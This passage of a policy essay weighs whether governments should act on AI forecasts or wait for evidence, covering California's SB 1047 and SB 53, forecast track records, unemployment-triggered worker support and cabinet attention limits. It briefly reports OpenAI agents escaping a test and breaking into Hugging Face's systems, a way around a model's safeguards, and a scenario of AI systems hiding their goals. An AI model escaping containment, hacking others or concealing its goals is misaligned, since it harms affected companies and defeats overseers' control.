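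Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it ignored whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted regulation to follow evidence about how AI was developing. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts he convened, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". SB 53 follows that approach by requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, review them every year, and publish a report before releasing a model. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's liability for catastrophes.

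Few people who ask for more evidence say beforehand what would satisfy them. Ball did, and he kept his word. But he alone judged whether the evidence had appeared, which a government with several ministers and an opposition would find harder to arrange. The dates are also a problem for his case. o1 came out about two weeks before the veto, so the evidence he had asked for arrived while the bill was still on the governor's desk. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, more than 15 months after o1, even though legislators had started from an existing bill. No model caused a catastrophe in those months, so the delay did no visible harm, but it gives some idea of how long a legislature needs even after the evidence is clear.

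New York and Illinois have since adopted their own laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Illinois also requires outside audits. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state did not think the incident met SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have signed the original one. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that the company now wanted a stronger law.

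The gap matters because lawmakers partly intended SB 53 to supply evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which a government that acts too soon may entrench a bad policy and one that waits may leave people exposed. They think the law can ease this dilemma by showing officials what companies know about risks. From 2027 the emergency services office will publish a yearly summary of reported incidents. If the threshold doesn't change, the summary could omit incidents like the best-known one from the law's first year.

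### Four claims behind the argument

People who favor waiting argue that most distant forecasts fail, that rules lock in their makers' assumptions, that preparing for a future that never comes wastes attention, and that observed effects make clear what the problem is and build political support.

Even if most distant forecasts fail, the consequences may come too soon for governments to watch for them first. Todd found that most of the recent forecasts of AI progress were too slow. A forecast can also be good enough for one purpose and too vague for another. In his 2025 essay, Ball predicted that AI-assisted hacking would be unmistakable by about the end of 2026, and he expected criminals and other malicious actors to be responsible. He was about right on the subject and the date, but in the Hugging Face case the hacker was a developer's own system. A hospital that had improved its defences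 because of his prediction would have spent its money well, but a law aimed only at criminals would have missed the developers.

The lock-in claim is stronger. Ball's example is SB 1047, which would have written thresholds for training computation into statute. He thinks these were outdated even before the bill was vetoed, presumably because o1 gained much of its ability by reasoning for longer when it answered. But SB 53, which he supported, also defines the models it covers by their training computation. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definitions. In the final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

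That has probably not locked California in so far. On the first day of the new legislative session in December 2026, lawmakers introduced bills on AI that improves itself and on independent oversight of developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A light law seems to have made a stricter one easier to propose. However, Singer and colleagues expect early decisions about which companies the law covers, and how much detail they must publish, to shape California's policy for years. Other states have copied the framework, so a mistake in it would affect them too. A draft federal law, which had not been formally introduced by December, would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, which could freeze whatever they had enacted.

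Preparing for a future that never comes wastes less of a government's attention if the preparation is useful anyway. If accountants keep their jobs, a retraining scheme built only for them is wasted, but a faster benefits system still helps in the next recession. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, which reviews American bills on AI and jobs, says that overreaction could misallocate resources, while too little preparation could leave workers without support. Waiting saves attention only if the predicted future doesn't come. If it does, ministers have to spend far more time on it during a crisis.

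The incidents of summer 2026 support the claim that observed effects show what the problem is. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the incidents happened during research and testing, before the companies had released the models. Rules that apply only at release would have come too late. But the duties in SB 1047, the bill that Ball thought too speculative, would have begun before training and so covered the stage at which the incidents happened, though nobody can show that the bill would have prevented the break-in.

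OpenAI's change of position on SB 53 suggests that visible effects win support. In April 2026 the company published ideas for sharing the gains from AI, such as a national wealth fund and heavier taxes on capital. According to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), these ideas would become politically viable only if AI's disruption was severe enough to scramble American political coalitions. A government that waits for such support may get it only after the damage has occurred.

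People may also misread what they see. Ball expected that in a weak labour market many would blame AI for all job losses, even if it caused only a small part of them. An official who waited for public concern about AI and jobs before acting might be responding to an ordinary recession.

### Which evidence should start which policy

Sarma and colleagues advise using different signposts for different policies, which makes the moderate reading more precise. Years can pass between a system first demonstrating an ability, firms using it, and society changing as a result. A government that waits for social change in every field will act too late in some, and one that reacts to every demonstration will often act too early.

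| Policy | Evidence that should start it | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | What a model can do when tested | Access to models before release, and staff who can judge the results |
| Help for workers | Measured job losses, wages and productivity | Benefit systems, training places and room in the budget |
| Research and skills | None, since support should be continuous | Steady funding |

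Sarma and colleagues add that a laboratory demonstration does not settle how dangerous an ability is to security. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair those flaws, and attackers may face obstacles that the test left out. The staff who judge the results therefore have to understand hospitals and power stations as well as AI.

Governments can wait for measured effects before helping workers only if the means to help them already exist, and these take years to build. They include unemployment insurance, retraining, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and room in the budget. If a government starts building them only when people lose their jobs, those people will go without help during the worst period. Sarma and colleagues also think voters will not keep supporting investment in AI unless they believe the government can manage the disruption.

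Their advice on workers assumes that disruption unfolds over years. If AI took over a wide range of office work quickly, retraining could fail even if it was ready, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. The categories also overlap in practice. Suppose a test shows that a model can do a week of a programmer's work unaided. The interior ministry would worry about hacking and act at once, while the finance ministry would wait for programmers' wages to fall, and the cabinet would have to explain why it was both acting and waiting.

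### Tying help for workers to the unemployment rate

Several proposals from 2026 would tie the amount of support workers receive to measured effects. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests "adaptive safety nets", in which governments would first make sure that existing benefits work at scale, then define support that starts automatically. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a much more detailed plan for the United States, with three tiers and the unemployment rate as the main trigger. Anthropic makes the Claude models, so it has an interest in how the public sees AI's effect on jobs.

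| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with people losing and changing jobs faster | Investment accounts for all citizens, top-up pay for displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs, training grants linked to employers |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, monthly payments to people who have used it up, help for the hardest-hit industries |
| Above any past peak | Income support lasting years and moving towards the same amount for everyone, with new taxes to pay for it |

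Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because it is widely understood and regularly measured. It also wants governments to watch how many people have stopped looking for work, how many want more hours, what workers earn and what share of national income goes to them. These additions matter because official figures normally count people as unemployed only if they are looking for a job. A graduate who gives up after a year of applications is no longer counted, and neither is a translator who retires early at 58.

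Anthropic argues that before any trigger could work, governments would need to collect better data on how firms use AI, create a small unit to interpret the data, and repair the systems that pay benefits. During the pandemic, many American states ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems that could not handle the number of claims. They took months to carry out emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

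The United States already has an automatic trigger of this kind. A programme established in 1970 extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. According to Anthropic, the programme can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. Anthropic suggests a reformed trigger that works automatically and in the same way in every state. At around 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support rules to slow how quickly firms replace workers, as long as the rules applied to all firms, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others.

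The unemployment rate has an advantage over the ministry's earlier signpost, vacancies for junior accountants. If unemployment rises because of an ordinary recession, acting on it wastes little, since unemployed people need money whether or not AI took their jobs. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* makes a similar case for programmes open to all jobless workers, not only those who can prove that AI replaced them. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* also argues for unemployment insurance over a new programme, because it already exists in every state and can respond to many kinds of shock.

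Longer benefits help people through a temporary shock, but Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that unemployment insurance was not designed to carry an economy through a permanent change in the work people do. Anthropic agrees that temporary and permanent losses require different responses, and warns that some of its early measures could do harm if the losses prove permanent. Tax credits for firms that keep their staff, for example, would tie people's income to jobs that were disappearing. An official cannot use a 10% trigger to distinguish the two kinds of loss, because the rate would look the same in both cases for the first months.

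Anthropic's plan also contains measures that would come too late if they waited for a trigger. It would open the investment accounts now, before any disruption is visible, because the money needs years to grow. This relies on a forecast, but the accounts would still have some value if the forecast were wrong. The plan is vaguest about the highest tier, where AI companies would probably pay most. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share and lists possible taxes on AI use and on capital, but it does not yet recommend any.

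### Inaction sets a course too

A reader commenting on Ball's essay agreed that regulation is path-dependent, but argued that caution also locks a government into a path, that of inaction during what may be the critical period. Ball predicted that the politics of AI would become coarser and more populist. If he is right, an official who waits learns more about which policies are wise but has less chance of passing one.

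The bank example can include this cost too. With a rule that is slow to repeal, the ministry needed a 46% chance of a fault before acting. Suppose that while it waits, banks dismiss the staff who could run payments by hand, so that a fault would cost €130 million instead of €100 million. The threshold falls to about 38%. Lock-in from waiting belongs in the calculation just as lock-in from regulating does, so an official who counts only the latter will wait too long.

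The American government's handling of new models in June 2026 shows how a government without rules in place can resort to ad hoc orders. The Trump administration had promised not to interfere with the industry. Early that month Anthropic released two models that were unusually good at finding software flaws, Mythos 5 and a restricted version for consumers, Fable 5. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, recounts that within days the administration ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. OpenAI held back its own new models at the government's request.

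Weeks later the government had still not officially explained why it had imposed or lifted the restrictions. Anonymous officials pointed to a way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon had found, but according to Bailey the same weakness existed in less capable models that had been public since October 2025. He concludes that without shared standards the government couldn't tell whether a danger was new or an old one in a more powerful model. He also thinks that delays in building capacity do more harm as AI advances, and that each improvised decision sets a precedent.

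Ball, one of the critics, wrote in FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that a testing programme the White House called voluntary had become a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew its requirements. The federal government had waited for rules to become necessary, and so ended up with a heavier intervention than a reporting law.

Ball could fairly answer that SB 1047 would not have stopped the White House from intervening, and that the officials acted rashly because they lacked the kind of evidence he wants. But this answer supports the moderate reading over the strict one. Technical staff and an agreed way to rate a model's dangers would have let officials respond to what they saw, but both had to be in place before June, when the need for them was still only a forecast.

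### Warning time and lead time

The moderate reading works only if warning time exceeds lead time, and a government can influence both. Suppose a country has a labour force of 10 million and a benefits system that would collapse at 10% unemployment. If the finance ministry starts rebuilding the system when unemployment reaches 6%, it has to finish before another 400,000 people are out of work. If rebuilding takes 24 months, the ministry will finish in time only if the number of unemployed people rises by less than about 17,000 a month on average.

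Suppose instead that the ministry rebuilds the software now and leaves only the higher payments, which take six months, for later. It can then cope with a rise of about 67,000 a month. The forecast is unchanged, but the ministry can now safely wait for the signs in many more futures. If the unemployment figures appear two months late, however, it can cope with only 50,000 a month.

Some of the delay is outside the ministry's control, because parliament has to vote on the payments and ministers have to believe the figures. Records of past crises show whether warnings came early enough and whether governments acted on them.

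Some dangers could come with so little warning that no reduction in lead time would be enough. In GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, for example, the leading AI systems have hidden goals. If the systems gave no sign of these goals until they acted on them, there would be no warning, and a ministry that prepared only for what it could observe early would have no plan. An official who wants protection against that danger has to justify the spending with a forecast.

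## How much long-run forecasts can tell a government

A ministry that waits for signs also relies on a forecast, because it assumes that the early dates are wrong. An official choosing between acting and waiting needs to know why the published dates differ so much and how accurate past forecasts this far ahead have been.

### Why the dates differ

Lifland and colleagues published their dates in November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It also surveyed superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting political and economic events. The largest group, 2,778 AI researchers, answered AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) in October 2023, and Sarma and colleagues discuss the results.

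| Forecasters | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Panel experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
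| Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers | Machines that can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

AI researchers' dates for machines that can do every task and for full automation of every job are 69 years apart, although a machine that can do every task can also do every job made up of those tasks. Sarma and colleagues say the second date is later because full automation also requires firms to adopt the machines. But respondents were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption, so much of the gap probably comes from the wording. Sarma and colleagues also report that rephrasing the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. The dates also change between surveys. AI researchers' date for machines that can do every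 task was 2060 in one survey and 2047 a year later.

An official who takes the panel's "2050" as the date to plan for also misreads it. The date is conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that condition, the median expert gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, and even odds only in the late 2050s. Combining medians like this is rough, but it means that the forecast people quote as a reason for calm still includes about a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives within 13 years, early enough to matter for a pension reform.

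The AI Futures Project uses a stricter definition than the panel, so wording explains much less of the gap between their dates. The panel's question does push its date back by requiring that the AI not cost too much and that a majority of the panel agree it exists. These conditions might account for a few years of a gap of more than twenty. The panel also answered six months before evidence emerged of faster AI research inside one company. That evidence led Lifland and colleagues to move their dates earlier, and nobody knows how far it would have moved the panel's.

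Forecasters can disagree even when they share a definition, an office and a model. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, put his median date for AI that outdoes top experts at the end of 2030, while his colleague Eli Lifland put his at the start of 2035. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts made up roughly half the variation in the panel's forecasts, and that the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the ministry could find out which experts held the best view, it would remove only about half of the spread.

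Some forecasters who seem to disagree are predicting different events. As Sarma and colleagues point out, an AI researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing sectors. AI may spread faster, because anyone with an internet connection can use it, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A finance ministry needs to know when AI will affect jobs, but most published forecasts are about when AI will first reach a given ability.

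### Following one forecast through its revisions

Since 2018, Kokotajlo has published forecasts of when AI will be able to outdo human experts, so his record is one of the few that a ministry could have followed for years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates. The group derived the two earliest from probabilities he gave at the time.

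| When he made the forecast | Middle date |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 |

The title of *AI 2027* misled many readers. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their median dates were somewhat later. The median is later because AI might be delayed by decades but cannot arrive before today, so the later half of the probability is spread over many more years. Several newspapers then compared the old most likely year with the new median and overstated the delay.

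AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their dates slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, new evidence suggested that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given that less than a 4% chance by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. They then combined several methods, which gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for the automated researcher. One method kept only the runs of the August model that matched the new evidence.

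Suppose the finance ministry needs three years to build its retraining scheme. In December 2022 it decides to build whenever Kokotajlo's middle date is three years away or less, and to stop otherwise. The date was then mid-2027, so work would have started in mid-2024. In February 2025 he moved the date to 2028, so the ministry would have stopped after about eight months, and by the following winter its trainers would have found other jobs. It would have started again in 2026, by November at the latest, and the scheme would open in 2029. If the ministry had kept to its 2022 plan, the scheme would open in mid-2027.

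The ministry that followed every revision will have no scheme ready if AI takes over office work in 2028, while the one that ignored them will have paid for years of empty classrooms if it happens in 2031. The first ministry could have avoided most of the trouble with a rule to start when the forecast date was three years away and stop only if the date moved more than six years away. Kokotajlo's date was never more than five years away after mid-2024, so the ministry would have kept building throughout.

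The choice of forecaster mattered more than the revisions. Lifland's middle date moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, so a ministry that followed him would have built nothing before 2026. A ministry that used the panel's date of 2050 would not start until 2047.

### How good the forecasts have been over a year or two

Long-run AI forecasts can't be checked yet, but some short-run ones can. At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median predictions with the results. Most of the forecasters had worked or studied in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

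| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Small |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | Small |
| Repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
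| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | Too fast |

The forecasters did well on test scores and badly on revenue and public opinion, which matter more to a finance ministry. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculated that even with the correct figure, the two- to threefold yearly growth that many of them assumed would have produced at most $19.2 billion. The forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate, but one event happening after a 30% forecast is weak evidence that the forecast was wrong.

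So far, such scores do not help an official decide whose long-run dates to trust, because respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Someone can predict next year's test scores accurately and still be wrong about what they mean for the economy.

Some of the forecasts that Todd found too slow missed by much more. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected that AI would not solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' panel had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion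 in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The *AI 2027* scenario also underestimated revenue, though it was too fast on most measures.

Todd chose which forecasts to score and scored his own, so the exact ranking of forecasters deserves some caution. But the forecasters' error on mathematics is too large to depend on his scoring. He also found that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet. The ministry would therefore have been wrong to use forecasts of capability as forecasts of layoffs, even after correcting them for underestimating the speed of progress.

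### How good forecasts are over decades

A small error in the assumed pace of AI progress affects long-run forecasts more than short-run ones. If AI advances at 70% of the speed a forecaster assumed, an event forecast for two years ahead will happen months late, but one forecast for fifteen years ahead will happen more than six years late. A government scheme timed to the fifteen-year forecast would then start two elections too early.

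Few people have scored long-run forecasts, because someone has to write them down and then wait. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored predictions about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, had collected the predictions in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years, so the last ones came due in 2022. The researchers chose these subjects, which change rarely, to give the forecasters a fair chance.

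Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat generalists at predicting which countries would get the bomb, but specialists in borders did no better than generalists at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster over time on borders, where expertise had given no advantage in the shorter forecasts. The specialists' lead on proliferation depended on a few rare events. It would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

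The study suggests a simple test for officials. If experts in a subject cannot beat well-informed outsiders on forecasts for the next year or two, officials have little reason to trust their forecasts for the next twenty-five. If they can, their longer forecasts deserve some weight, though how much is uncertain because the study covered only two subjects. The study probably makes AI forecasting look easier than it is, because nuclear programmes take years and leave evidence, whereas the measures that AI forecasters predict have changed by large amounts every year.

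Forecasts of human-level AI have two further weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues report an analysis of old predictions which found that forecasters tend to place such AI 15 to 25 years in the future whenever someone asks them. The panel's date of 2050 was 24 years away and fits this pattern, but the analysis used limited data, and a forecast that fits the pattern can still be right. The forecast dates also change a lot. On Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate predictions, the middle date went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, partly because of an easier definition. Users scored well on short-run questions throughout that period, but their long-run forecast still changed by decades.

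At a conference in June 2026, Tetlock said that people often have "very limited predictive ability" but are then very confident in the explanations they build afterwards (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). In 2035, the course AI took will look obvious to a ministry, which may judge the officials of 2026 as if they should have foreseen it.

### Whether to use probabilities of extinction

The sharpest dispute about AI forecasts is over the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their AI policy newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use such estimates. They don't object to researchers making them or companies using them.

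Narayanan and Kapoor think that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic using past cases, a theory or personal judgement. An insurer looks at past accidents of similar drivers. An astronomer can estimate the odds of an asteroid impact larger than any on record by using a physical model that relates the size of asteroids to how often they strike. There are no past cases of extinction through AI and no theory of it comparable to the asteroid model, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, after forecasters had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The estimates of an AI expert in the upper part of the range (12%) and a superforecaster in the lower part (close to zero) differed by a factor of at least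 100.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scores cannot reveal errors about rare events, which is a problem for a government that trusts whoever has the best record on other questions. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, if the two forecast different sets of events, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first, who is plainly better, almost certainly came out ahead. If they forecast the same events, a rough calculation reduces the number to about 100,000, which is still more than any person will ever make. The same rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to round up.

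Their objection is also political. They argue that a government must explain the limits it places on people, and that citizens need not accept a guess as an explanation. Their example is a ban on publishing AI models openly, which would heavily burden companies and researchers to guard against a speculative danger.

Uncertainty is also an argument against confident inaction. A government that declines to prepare is acting as if the danger were too unlikely to be worth preparing for, and it can justify that judgement no better than an alarmed forecaster can justify 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time there is concrete evidence of such a danger, it may be too late. Without numerical forecasts, officials would still act on hunches but would describe them more vaguely. Tetlock complains that experts use phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to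 80%. In 1976 the White House received a warning of "a strong possibility" of a swine flu epidemic, on behalf of advisers who mostly meant between 2% and 20%.

The hundredfold disagreement also matters less than it seems for some decisions. If a measure were worth its cost at a 0.2% chance of extinction or higher, the median superforecaster would support it, and so would an AI expert at the lower quartile, whose estimate was 0.25%. Only superforecasters near the bottom of their range would oppose it. If the measure were worth its cost only at 2% or above, the median AI expert would support it, but even a superforecaster at the upper quartile, whose estimate was 1%, would not. The probabilities are most misleading in this second case, because the decision depends entirely on whom the minister believes. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice therefore applies well to expensive restrictions such as a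 ban on open models, and poorly to an office that tests AI systems.

Sarma and colleagues add that some of the evidence behind AI forecasts is better than guesswork. The computation used to train leading models depends on the economics of hardware, and investors have staked money on the data centres. They cite an estimate that this computation grows four- to fivefold a year. If that continues, leading models in three years will have used roughly 60 to 125 times as much as today's. A ministry can plan on roughly that figure, and it would notice quickly if the growth stopped.

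But turning computation into a date requires another step, which is weak. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared the growth of computing with estimates of the human brain's computation and arrived at about 2050. Later analyses updated the trends in the same kind of model and arrived at about 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions about the brain far shakier than anything in the study of asteroids. So Sarma and colleagues' reply holds for forecasts of computing power over the next few years, but much less for the probability that the resulting systems will escape human control.

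The ministry mostly worries about outcomes less extreme than extinction. It has records of recessions, cyberattacks and earlier waves of automation. None of these is quite like what AI might cause, but all are more useful than any precedent for extinction. An official who rejects a 3% chance of extinction can still accept a forecast that more hospitals will suffer cyberattacks next year.

### Why a correct probability may not help

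Suppose the ministry had a perfect forecaster, who put the chance of a major failure of the tax computers by 2030 at 40%, and the chance of a hidden fault in the banks' AI at 10%. Either would cost €500 million. The ministry can afford only one of two protective programmes, each costing €15 million. New tax software would lower the chance of a tax failure from 40% to 38%, and inspecting the banks would lower the chance of a fault in their AI from 10% to 2%. On average, the tax programme would prevent €10 million of losses, which is less than it costs, and the bank programme would prevent €40 million. The ministry should therefore inspect the banks, even though the tax computers are four times as likely to fail.

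The rule that preparing is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C assumes that preparation prevents the whole loss. If preparation only lowers the chance of the loss from p₀ to p₁, it is worthwhile when (p₀ − p₁) × L is greater than C. Published forecasts almost never give p₁. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why governments have made so little use of forecasts. They recommend conditional forecasts, which state how likely an outcome is if something else happens first. For example, a conditional forecast could estimate how the date of human-level AI would change if a government restricted investment.

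A conditional forecast can depend on evidence or on an action, and a ministry needs both kinds. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters for predictions that depended on evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one question was whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert put the probability at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. In a scenario where AI already outperformed human researchers on projects lasting a month, the median superforecaster's estimate rose to 18%. With so few people the numbers are only indicative, but a government can use them to judge which observation should change its mind and roughly by how much, though not what to do about it.

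Forecasts that depend on an action are harder to interpret. Suppose a forecaster says that unemployment is more likely to reach 10% in countries that set up AI retraining schemes than in countries that do not. The schemes may not cause any of the difference, because governments set them up when they see layoffs coming. A ministry would do better to ask the forecaster what would happen if it funded a scheme next spring for reasons unrelated to the labour market, and what would happen if it did not. Even then, the forecasts will be hard to score, because only one of the two futures will occur.

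Karger, who directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute, told the same conference that researchers should start with the questions policymakers care about instead of those in the academic literature. A ministry once had to pay a team of superforecasters thousands of dollars and wait weeks for forecasts, but asking many such questions has become cheap. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear whether they do as well on conditional questions.

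Governments that act on AI forecasts can also change whether those forecasts come true. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and they publish their dates partly in the hope that somebody will. If the United States and China agreed to a pause, the 2027 date would be missed, but that wouldn't make it a bad forecast. A mid-sized country can't move the date much, so its finance ministry would get more use from forecasts of how much damage AI would do on a given timeline, with and without a particular measure. The ministry could learn something about this in advance by opening the retraining scheme in a few randomly chosen regions. It would ask forecasters beforehand how many more people would find work there than elsewhere, then compare their answers with the results a year later.

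## How much a government can attend to at once

Inexpensive forecasts do not increase a finance ministry's capacity to act on them. Even if the ministry put a hundred conditional questions to AI forecasters and had good answers within days, someone with authority would still have to read them, decide what to do and defend the decision in parliament.

### Many departments and one queue

Most of a government works in parallel. The tax authority can replace its computers while the health department buys vaccines. But a decision that needs new money, breaks a promise or favours one department over another goes to a few people, usually the head of government, the finance minister and a handful of colleagues. They deal with matters one at a time and tend to see each at least twice, first when officials ask whether to work on it and again when the officials come back with options.

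In a 2025 essay, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark imagined a senior policymaker's morning. Before reaching work, the policymaker has worried about a land war in Europe, trade, inflation, and the United States and China. A classified briefing then describes seventeen groups planning attacks on the public. Next, an earnest young person with a PhD warns that something like a god will emerge from computer technology within two years. Clark invented the scene to help people who worry about AI understand the officials they lobby, so it isn't evidence of how officials spend their time. But it shows why it is hard for officials to attend to AI. The other dangers already have a department, a budget and a list of options, while the visitor cannot say how likely the disaster is or what the policymaker should order.

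A cabinet committee that meets every fortnight and takes three items each time can consider 78 items a year. If the government wanted to prepare for five futures and asked six departments to report every quarter on how ready they were for each, the committee would receive 120 reports a year. Even if it discussed nothing else, its backlog would grow by 42 reports a year. If it took the reports in order, one that arrived at the end of the first year would wait more than six months, and one that arrived at the end of the second would wait about 13 months. By then the same department would have sent four newer reports on the same future.

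No committee would give all its time to AI. If AI gets one item at each meeting, the committee has 26 slots a year and can hear about a fifth of the reports. It could instead discuss each future once a quarter with all six departments together, which would take 20 slots, but each department would get only five minutes of a half-hour item. Hearing each department separately on every future once a year would take 30 slots, more than the committee has. It could fit in separate hearings with each department twice a year if it covered only two futures, which would take 24 slots.

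Matters can also wait a long time even when the calendar is not full. Suppose they come up at irregular times, each takes one slot, and the 78 slots are spread evenly over the year, or 1.5 a week. In the standard model of such a queue, the average wait in weeks is ρ / (2μ(1 − ρ)), where μ is the number of slots a week and ρ is the share of slots in use. The average wait is about two days if the committee uses half its slots, three weeks if it uses 90%, and more than six weeks if it uses 95%. A government that fills its calendar with readiness reviews therefore delays its response to unexpected matters.

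In practice, ministers would take emergencies first. British cabinet committees also settle much of their business by letter, so the number of slots is less rigid than in the example. But when urgent matters go first, the shortage of slots delays only the less urgent ones, and a review of readiness for a future that may never come can always be put off until the next meeting.

### Long neglect, then a rush

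Governments receive far more information about problems than their leaders can consider. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner built a theory of policy change on this limit, most fully in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). Leaders ignore most of the information, so a programme carries on with small adjustments while the problem it deals with changes. Then a scandal or a disaster forces them to look, and they try to correct years of drift at once. Jones and Baumgartner call this disproportionate information processing, because leaders respond too little for a long time and then too much.

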